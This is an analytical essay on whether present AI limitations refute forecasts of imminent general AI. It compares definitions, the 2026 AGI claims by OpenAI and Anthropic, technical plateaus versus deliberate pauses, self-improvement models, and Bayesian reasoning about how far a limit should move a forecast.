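# Do Current AI Limits Refute Claims of Imminent General AI? Telling a Technical Plateau from a Deliberate Pause

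## The claims, the limits and the kinds of slowdown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Researchers have argued about how near it is since the field began in the 1950s. Sceptics have usually pointed to what existing systems get wrong, arguing that a machine that fails at things an ordinary employee does every week can hardly be close to AGI. People who expect AGI soon answer that the list of failures keeps shrinking, and that how fast it shrinks matters more than its current length.

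The argument became harder to judge in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Nine days later the chief executives of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both calling for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and that developers therefore had to slow down.

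This is consistent, since someone who thinks a technology is dangerous because it moves fast has good reason to ask for a slowdown. But such requests weaken a piece of evidence that sceptics could once rely on. If progress had visibly slowed in 2023, the natural conclusion would have been that the methods were reaching their limits, because the large developers showed little wish to go slower. A slowdown at the end of 2026 could mean the same thing, or it could mean that developers are holding back, and the two explanations lead to very different estimates of how far off AGI is.

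### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" dates from 1997. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a definition from that year, written for a discussion of international security, which covers systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The best-known definition today comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. The definition also contains no condition about cost.

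Surveys of researchers use stricter wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were asked to set aside work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

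The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why it is so large. Only the machine intelligence question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the labour question followed a series of questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), which may have made people think harder about awkward cases. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task". The format of the question mattered even when the definition stayed the same. People who gave a probability for fixed years put the midpoint for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while people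 who gave a year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The answers date from autumn 2023, and many forecasters have changed their dates since, but this sensitivity to wording is a reason to treat any AGI date, early or late, with care.

The same label can also have different definitions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the survey's abbreviation, HLMI, for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition leaves out physical work and the requirement to be cheaper, and the median forecaster there expected such AI in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), quotes an older survey definition that requires only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

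Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His definition, which he repeats in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The model can use everything a remote worker can and work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It needs no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the computers that trained it can run millions of copies. This standard is higher than OpenAI's on intellect and speed but lower than the survey's on physical work.

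A few imaginary systems show how far the definitions come apart.

| Imaginary system | OpenAI's charter | The two survey definitions | "Powerful AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the best people at all computer work, in millions of fast copies, but cannot control a robot well enough to wire a house | Depends on how much valuable work is physical | No | Yes |
| Does 60% of paid work, by any measure, better than people and is hopeless at the rest | Yes | No | Probably not |
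| Does every task better than people, but costs ten times their wages | Yes | No | Only if it is also fast and can run in millions of copies |
| Thousands of separate specialist machines that together do every job better and more cheaply | Arguably | Yes | No |

The last row follows from the survey's wording, which refers to what "machines" can do and doesn't require one machine to do it all. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out to Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does nothing else. The first large language models (systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, so on this view AGI arrived several years ago.

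Other researchers in the same article think current systems fall short, and their reasons are examples of a capability limit, which is a kind of task that the best current systems fail at or do unreliably. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than a human from far less reading, whereas today's models consume most of the internet. Ben Goertzel, who also worked on AGI in that period, had been using Astra and found that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. If Goertzel is right, his complaint counts fairly directly against current systems being "powerful AI", because that definition includes writing extremely good novels and proving unsolved theorems. But none of the four main definitions restricts how much a system may read before it becomes competent, so a model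 could learn as wastefully as Bach describes and still satisfy all of them. Wasteful learning might still keep a system from meeting those definitions, but that needs a further argument.

### Who has claimed what, and by when

Amodei has estimated at least twice when powerful AI, as he defines it, could arrive. In October 2024, he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. In January 2026, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, which means 2027 or early 2028, but again that it could be considerably further out. He thought there was "a decent chance" of that early arrival and a very strong chance of arrival within the next few years. He also estimated that a narrower ability, the current generation of AI autonomously building the next, might be one to two years away.

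The phrase "could be as early as" makes the 2024 claim weak, because it will still be true if 2026 ends without powerful AI. The January essay makes the bolder claim that if the exponential trend in capabilities continues, AI is certain to overtake people at practically every kind of task within a few years. A deliberate slowdown of the sort Amodei asked for eight months later would break that condition.

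On 3 September 2026, Brockman placed AGI in the present, but how much he was claiming is less clear. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the launch announcement said Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and presents this alongside the charter's definition. But Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, as it once was in an agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That somewhat undersells Astra, which OpenAI says can lay out a printed circuit board and fill out a draft tax return, but it is a fair judgment of Brockman's claim, because he named no test that Astra had passed and a lesser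 model would have failed.

Three days later, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) gave a different account in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, reporting that OpenAI executives put the work towards AGI at 80% complete and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. This report is second-hand and fits badly with Brockman's remarks. Its deadline makes it the most exact of these claims, but outsiders may have no way to check whether OpenAI met it, because the system would be internal.

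### Capability, use and effect

People who put a date on AGI can mean different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people build it into widely used products and ways of working; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right.

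The gaps between these events can be long. American factories began installing electric power two to four decades before overall manufacturing productivity reflected the gains. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the factory figure doesn't apply directly to AI. Still, even people who expect powerful AI soon expect delays afterwards. In 2024, Amodei estimated that the benefits he described would take five to ten years after powerful AI arrived, because cells take time to grow, experiments often have to happen in sequence, and clinical trials have legal requirements that intelligence alone cannot remove.

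Even specialists can easily confuse what AI is able to do with whether people adopt it. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full-automation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were instructed to think about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues had suspected that some of their respondents read it the same way. The mistake matters when people use a limit as evidence. A study that finds no loss of jobs to AI is evidence about the technology's effect, but rather weak evidence about what the best model can do. A public chatbot's failure is evidence about the models a company has chosen to sell, which may not be its best.

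### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers produce one in stages and can stop or slow down at any stage.

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the errors slightly smaller. This simple exercise produces a broadly useful model because predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Pretraining also requires many chips. Fried reported that OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run to date, with more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas.

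Developers then train the pretrained model further, and by 2026 much of that work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, many times. A grader (a person, another model or automatic tests) scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. This stage turns a model that predicts text into one that can work through long tasks.

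Evaluation starts during training and continues after it. Staff and outside testers measure the model's abilities, including the harm it could do if misused. OpenAI placed Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity based on its evaluations, the first of its models to reach that level. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

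Releasing a model involves a series of decisions. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations; paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. It restricted the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

What outsiders see depends on the stage of development at which a company stops. If it halts pretraining, the public may notice nothing for months, because models already in later stages keep coming out until the missing model would have been due. If it delays a release, public test scores stop rising at once, though the company's staff may be working with a better model. A company can also have several models at different stages at the same time, so stopping one training run need not stop the others.

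### Ways in which progress can slow

A plateau is a lasting slowdown that happens because more work with the available methods brings little improvement. Expert systems, the programs of hand-written rules that companies bought in large numbers in the 1980s, reached a plateau. They could not learn, they made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs, and they became too expensive to maintain. Adding rules increased the maintenance without fixing the other problems.

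An input shortage can look similar from outside, but the methods would still improve if they had more computing power, energy, data or money. In 1974 the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a contract worth three million dollars a year for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, because the system understood spoken English only when the words came in a particular order. The approach still had plenty of room to improve when the funding ended. Commercial products later used the group's techniques, and by 2001 the market for speech recognition had reached four billion dollars.

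The remaining kinds are forms of restraint, in which a developer chooses to train, use or release less capable AI than it could. A pause is a deliberate and temporary stop to some stage of development. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The large developers carried on. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach people much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026, leading companies paused or delayed some training for safety reasons.

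Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. The obvious example is Amodei's September proposal, which he says does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would confirm that they had done so. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. The further steps depend on others, since they require common limits among companies in democratic countries and then some agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei hopes to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and he expects progress to still seem fast. Under successful pacing, capability keeps rising, but more slowly, and the early part of a plateau could look much the same.

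A withheld release is a model that a company uses internally but does not offer to the public. Astra nearly fit this description before September. OpenAI had decided that the model's cyber capabilities could reach the critical threshold and slowed the release to add safety tests. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public products during those weeks would have underestimated its capabilities.

These causes can also occur together, as they did in the "AI winters" of roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when funding and interest fell. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but the results fell short. An official American committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government ended its support after spending about 20 million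 dollars. James Lighthill's report of 1973 had a similar effect on British research. In the second winter, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations caught up with them, and the market for expert systems collapsed over the following years. Each time, a technical failure disappointed funders, and the loss of their money made the failure harder to overcome.

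Neural network research suffered most. A 1969 book described what single-layer networks could not do. Its criticism does not apply to networks with several layers, but nobody yet knew how to train those, and for more than a decade few funders would support research into the problem. Some historians doubt that the first AI winter was as severe as its reputation suggests. Thomas Haigh notes that membership of the main American society for AI researchers almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, so the cuts at a few large laboratories may have hidden a growing field. Sarma and colleagues consider another winter plausible and list possible causes: a technical plateau, a bottleneck in computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or intervention by regulators. Of these, only a technical plateau would mean that the methods had reached their limits.

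## Working out what a present limit can refute

Rejecting a forecast of AGI by pointing to something AI cannot do relies on an argument with several steps, though most people state only one. Let T be the forecast's date and X the missing ability.

1. A developer or forecaster claims that AGI will arrive by T.
2. Current systems lack X.
3. AGI requires X.
4. X will not arrive by T.
5. So the claim is probably false.

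Premises 3 and 4 are enough for the conclusion. If AGI requires X, and nobody builds a system with X by T, there will be no AGI by T, whatever today's systems can do. Premise 2 matters only as a reason to believe premise 4. On its own it is a poor reason, because AI once lacked every ability it now has. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. The superforecasters could have described the systems of 2022 perfectly and still misjudged the next three years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, uses the episode to show that people who expected fast progress have often forecast better than their critics.

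Premise 3 needs care too, because it depends on what AGI means. An AI that cannot wire a house fails both survey definitions but may still count as Amodei's "powerful AI". A sceptic who is unsure of both premises can still cap the probability of AGI by T, which is at most the probability that X arrives by T plus the probability that AGI does not require X. Someone who gives X a 10% chance of arriving by T and is 80% sure that AGI requires it can rule out only forecasts above 30%. That is enough to rebut a confident claim that AGI will arrive by T, but not a forecaster who gives it a 20% chance and thinks that is reason enough to prepare.

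Critics can support premise 4 with evidence about how fast AI is improving, or with an argument about what its methods can ever achieve. Two other common objections, that the people predicting AGI have something to sell and that AGI's effects will be slow, don't directly bear on it.

### Too far to go in the time

Some critics accept that AI will keep improving but think it is still too far from general AI to get there soon. Ramez Naam, a technologist who predicted early how cheap solar power would become, has argued this in detail. His argument is based on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR publishes time horizons for benchmark tasks. By November 2026, OpenAI and Google had also released data on how their models performed in real work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts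 in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR's time horizons.

Benchmark scores implied that on 1 September the best AI could handle tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. The horizon on real work was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes in Google's, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long. Estimates matched to the companies' own models give smaller gaps, of 33 and 41 times. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks needing tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ordinary work.

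Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, and about five doublings would close a 33-fold gap. Williams gives the doubling time on METR's software tasks as roughly seven months since 2019 and closer to three or four months since 2024. Five doublings from December 2026 would take until between March and August 2028 at the recent pace, or until late 2029 at the older one. Both dates assume that horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, and Naam lists other objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Still, premise 4 requires this kind of evidence, which measures how quickly a gap is closing.

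People who expect AGI soon reply that progress is speeding up. In November METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and found no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. If that continues, extrapolating from past doubling times would put the dates too late. The two sides would then be disagreeing about whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement, rather than about the size of the gap.

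### The self-improvement loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an exact condition for this. Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. (Matching the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took about 700 times less training by 2026.) Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. That happens when

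ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, researchers find new improvements ε₁% faster. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the equivalent figure is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The other two elasticities describe the loop through AI. A 1% improvement in algorithms makes models ε₃% more capable, and a 1% increase in capability makes improvements come ε₂% faster. If the total is below 1, progress gradually stops unless somebody keeps adding people, chips or data.

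Cunningham and colleagues then measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. This implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Naam draws on the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Such a wide difference between careful people using much the same equations suggests that the public data cannot yet settle the matter, and both Naam and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to release more.

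In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam points out that OpenAI's use of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) grew 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. He also argues that running many copies of an AI in parallel makes it faster at many problems without making it much better at the hardest ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds the mathematical constraint that capability can head for infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of AI takes even a month to train and test, only twelve generations can fit in a year.

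*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sets Naam's argument beside that of Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host who disagrees. Patel writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it can practise a task thousands of times and a machine can check the answers, and that AI research is this kind of work. A good deal of it is, since a team can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but it is much harder to check whether the team chose a question worth months of computing.

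If Naam is right, his argument counts against forecasts in which AI takes over AI research and general ability follows within months. It counts much less against a forecast of AGI in 2030 based on steady progress, because companies are adding chips and staff, and a self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself still adds to what the extra chips achieve. Naam still expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly expects a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies but no fast takeoff.

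### The wrong kind of method

Another group of critics thinks that extending current methods will never produce AGI, however long it takes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in early 2025 that the field would not get to human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs" (interview quoted by Fortune, 2025). LLMs are large language models, and scaling means training bigger ones on more data with more computing power. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He thinks neural networks are good at rough pattern recognition but unreliable where exactness matters, and that dependable systems will have to combine them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and logical statements.

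François Chollet's objection starts from his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much practice it has had. By this definition, a program that becomes superb at a game after millions of rounds has shown skill but not much intelligence, and training it for another million rounds would not change that.

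The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (2025) surveyed 475 researchers for a report on the future of the field, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. More than 60% of respondents also thought that human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

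The question behind the 76% figure asked about a method and gave no date, so the figure is not a forecast, though critics often cite it as one. A respondent could expect AGI in 2028 and still agree that scaling alone would not produce it. Developers have also done more than scale. The models of 2026 were trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Training on that scale was only beginning to show results when the AAAI published its report, and it is debatable whether it counts as a "current approach" of early 2025. According to the report, most AI researchers five years earlier would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with sentences in plain English, which is a reason to be wary of the profession's instincts.

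Williams describes how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Anyone who thought language models were bound to fail at long, exact reasoning should find this hard to explain. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's view. Patel himself attributes AI's success in mathematics to thousands of rounds of practice on checkable answers, which is roughly what Chollet would expect from a system that acquires skills inefficiently and has an enormous budget. The two views differ on tasks for which nobody can supply the practice, such as founding a company in a new industry.

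In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that scaling language models will not be nearly enough. Even if he is right, the argument from method can't rule out AGI by 2028 without an estimate of how many innovations are missing and how fast researchers will find them. The companies say AI will find them. Newport dismisses this claim as a trope from the 1960s, but its age is not evidence about whether it is true now, when there are measurements to argue over.

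A critic of the method could avoid the question of how fast it is improving by showing that no system of a certain kind can ever perform a given task. *Perceptrons* (1969) showed this for some tasks, but only for neural networks with a single layer.

### Who is making the claim

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, focus less on what AI can do than on why powerful people keep promising AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say it helps executives raise billions while escaping accountability. They point to definitions that suit whoever offers them, such as one in a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender applies the same criticism to the field's name, which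 she says began as a marketing term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

This is an attack on premise 1. If "AGI" has no definite meaning, the claim that it will arrive by T is too vague to be true or false, and critics don't need to point to a missing ability to refute it. The criticism works well against Brockman's "spiritual concept" but badly against a forecast that replaces the word with a list of abilities, as the researchers' survey and Amodei's essay do. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That is a fair description of pretraining, but we can infer little from it about what a model can do afterwards. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that this sort of dismissal is politically harmful, because much of the left has persuaded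 itself that AI is something to mock and ignore, and has left the argument about its future to the right.

The field's record gives more support to the suspicion about motives. The AAAI report blames the AI winters on over-promising, and Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 was wrong by decades. But a motive to exaggerate makes a claim uninformative, not false. If a company raising money would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, the announcement is not evidence either way, and a careful reader looks at other evidence instead. Some of that evidence comes from people without such a stake. Williams notes that AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records also take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and a computer-checked proof is sound whoever paid for it. The AAAI report also questions whether companies really gain from a story in which their product ends humanity.

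The objection is strongest where an interested party controls the data. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's November assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help competitors. The report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's planned flotation, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible, and even Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's conclusions, regrets the redactions. None of this shows that METR's estimate is wrong, and METR's staff did see the redacted evidence. But outsiders cannot check the best available evidence that AI is speeding up its own improvement, so they should widen their range of estimates.

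### Powerful AI with slow effects

Other sceptics accept nearly everything the AI companies say about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that society will change at the same speed, because people and organisations have to change too. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

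The later essay sorts opinions along two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives take the first seriously and ignore the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the development of capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People at the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both potential and obstacles seriously. For example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, so they go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

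Slow adoption mostly does not refute the claim that AGI will arrive by a given date, because people who raise this objection do not deny that the capability will come. They expect hospitals, courts or offices to change slowly, but only definitions of AGI that include economic effects require such change. The objection is a serious argument against Amodei's hope of a century of progress compressed into a few years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws attention to another event, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Slow adoption would delay AI's economic effects but might do little to delay that point.

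*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies to the 2025 essay partly by suggesting that people like it because they want it to be true, which doesn't address the essay's argument. A better reply is that AI research takes place inside a few companies, which have strong reasons to use their own models and need nobody's permission to do so. AI could therefore transform the laboratories that build it even if hospitals adopt it slowly. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

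That is a claim about ability, so it belongs with the evidence for premise 4. It also leaves their position vulnerable, because better agents could close the chasm. Narayanan concedes in a separate note that AI could overcome its shortcomings in creativity and judgment in the near future. He expects a human bottleneck to remain even then, because people will keep the work that falls between well-specified tasks. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers.

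### Limits that move and limits that fall

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. People had long treated chess as a sign of intelligence, but critics said Deep Blue had won by brute-force calculation, without understanding. Reading printed text and recognising speech also came to be seen as ordinary engineering once machines could do them reliably. In her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, known as the AI effect, in which people stop counting the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it.

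The AI effect can make the argument from limits impossible to lose, because a critic who replaces X with a new ability whenever AI achieves the old one will always have a true premise 2 and never have to admit a mistake. But such a change can be legitimate. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won but could do almost nothing else, which showed that premise 3 was false for chess. Some philosophers defend reclassifying solved problems on these grounds. An honest critic admits that the old premise was wrong, then names a new X and gives a reason to think that this one does require general ability.

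Enthusiasts make the opposite error when they treat each fallen limit as proof that AGI is near. Like the critics, they assume that the task required general ability. Anyone who reasoned this way when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 would have expected AGI around the turn of the century. Narayanan objects to a similar leap in how people read a chart that Anthropic published about automation in its own work. He puts several stages between handing a task to AI and an intelligence explosion, including automating the task completely, automating a whole process and making progress faster. Reaching one stage does not show that the next will follow. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, warns his own side against treating it as the baseline.

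It is unclear whether AI's mathematical results of 2026 are like its success at chess. They are far broader than skill at one game, and they came from general models that also write software. But they came from a field in which a machine can check the answer. Their value as evidence about AGI depends on whether success there carries over to work that no machine can check, and Patel disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about whether it does.

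### How far one limit should move a forecast

Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic, meaning someone who accepts that capabilities are improving rapidly, doesn't call current systems "fancy auto-complete", and doesn't assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines could never reproduce. He remains a sceptic partly because changes as large and fast as those an imminent superintelligence would bring are very rare, so the claim needs unusually good evidence. But he knows of no knockdown argument for scepticism, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the other side could be right. In his view, even the best sceptical arguments show at most that the other side's forecasts are wrong about speed and scale, and the forecasts may still be right about direction.

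A limit that doesn't refute a forecast should still change it by some amount, which simple arithmetic can give. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone starts with a 40% probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and then learns that AI still cannot do X. The chance that AI would still be unable to do X today is 0.6 if AGI is coming by then and 0.9 if it is not.

Out of 100 such situations, AGI would be on the way in 40, and X would still stand in 24 of those (0.6 × 40). AGI would not be on the way in the other 60, and X would still stand in 54 of those (0.9 × 60). X would therefore stand in 78 situations, and AGI would be on the way in 24 of them, or about 31%. Even a genuine, undisputed limit lowers the forecast by only about nine percentage points, from 40% to 31%, because the limit would probably exist whether or not AGI is on the way.

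Now suppose the first number is 0.09 instead of 0.6, which means X would almost certainly have fallen already if AGI were two years away. X then stands in 3.6 of the 40 situations where AGI is coming and in 54 of the other 60. The forecast drops to 3.6 out of 57.6, or about 6%.

These results depend on the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that X would still stand if AGI were not coming, divided by the chance that it would if AGI were coming. The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 10 in the second. X could be equally difficult and important in both cases, but they differ in whether AI should have mastered it by now on the short timeline. A limit that forecasters expected to last until 2028 is therefore weak evidence against AGI in 2028.

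The same arithmetic shows how much a forecast should rise when a limit falls.

| Kind of limit | Chance it still stands if AGI is coming by end-2028 | Chance it still stands if not | Forecast if it stands | Forecast if it has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to last on either view | 0.6 | 0.9 | 31% | 73% |
| Should have fallen on the short timeline only | 0.09 | 0.9 | 6% | 86% |
| Likely to have fallen on either view | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% | 43% |

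The last row shows the enthusiast's error. Overcoming a limit that almost everyone expected to be overcome raises the forecast only from 40% to 43%. The top row, which may be more surprising, shows that a limit can barely affect the forecast while it persists and still change it a great deal once overcome. A sceptic who dismisses an early solution to a hard problem is therefore also making an error.

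A long list of limits is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because real failures are rarely independent. A single weakness, such as a poor memory for what happened last week, could make an AI bad at ten different jobs, and fixing it could remove all ten failures at once. Ten failures like the one in the top row would cut the forecast from 40% to about 1% only if they were independent.

Which limits AI should have overcome by now depends on the route to AGI that a forecaster expects. If AI will take over AI research first and gain other abilities soon after, clumsy robots and botched office work at the end of 2026 would be unsurprising, but AI that contributed nothing to its own development would be strong evidence against the forecast. If AGI will come through gradual improvement across all kinds of work, most office tasks should be close to solved two years before AGI arrives, so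 failure at them counts heavily against the forecast. A forecaster who never specifies a route can explain away nearly any limit.

The best tests come from people who wrote down in advance what would happen and when. *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is specific enough to compare with later data, and comparisons so far have given different results. Naam finds that the task lengths in the scenario are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Mowshowitz, relying on METR's assessment of Anthropic, finds that AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both findings could be right, because they cover different companies and measure different quantities. Naam's finding should lower a forecast based on the scenario, and Mowshowitz's should raise it, though by less than if Anthropic had let outsiders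 see the evidence.

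## Checking which limits still stand at the end of 2026

A limit counts against a forecast only if AI still has it, and people often still cite failures that no longer occur in newer models. Checking this requires knowing exactly what the system failed to do, which model it was and when, what tools, time and money it had, and whether it always fails or only sometimes.

### How to audit a claimed limit

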